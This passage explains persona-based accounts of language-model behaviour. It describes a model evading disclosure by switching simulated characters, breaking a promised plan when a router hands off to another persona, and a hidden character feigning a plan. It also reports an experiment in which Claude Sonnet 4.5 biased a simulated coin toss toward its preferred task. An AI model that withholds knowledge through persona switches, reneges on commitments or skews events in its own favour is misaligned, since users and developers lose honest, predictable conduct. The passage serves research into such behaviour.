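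They give an example of how this could look like deception. Developers want a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The network can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If it switches from Alice to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, the model withholds what it knows, but neither character lies. A model could break a plan in the same way. C might sincerely promise to recommend the deposit account, but when the user asks for something more exciting, the router switches to B, who never made that promise and recommends something else. Improving C's character would not help, so developers would have to find out what their training rewarded and change that.

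Other explanations for the shift would weaken other remedies. If a hidden character is playing the adviser, a written plan may be part of the act, and steering the adviser's persona may not change the hidden character's aims. Or the network may be continuing a story in which a careful adviser goes bad, much as the main character does in the television series *Breaking Bad*. Repeating the plan could then make matters worse, since characters who keep repeating a vow often go on to break it.

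Marks and colleagues tested whether the Assistant's preferences affect text outside its own replies. They wrote a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless probability problem and a request to help poison a city's water, and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete the message. It gave an 88% probability to heads, which meant the harmless task, and 1% to tails. Across many versions of the test, the model before post-training usually gave each outcome about 50%. This could mean that the network has preferences of its own, or that the Assistant's traits leak into everything it writes. Either way, a developer should be wary of letting a model simulate the event that decides whether its plan changes, because it may favour the outcome it prefers.

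Researchers could help distinguish these accounts by extending the branching test to vary the user's apparent preference separately from the bold and cautious passages. If a router trained on user approval determines the model's choice, the user's apparent preference should affect that choice more than the passages do.
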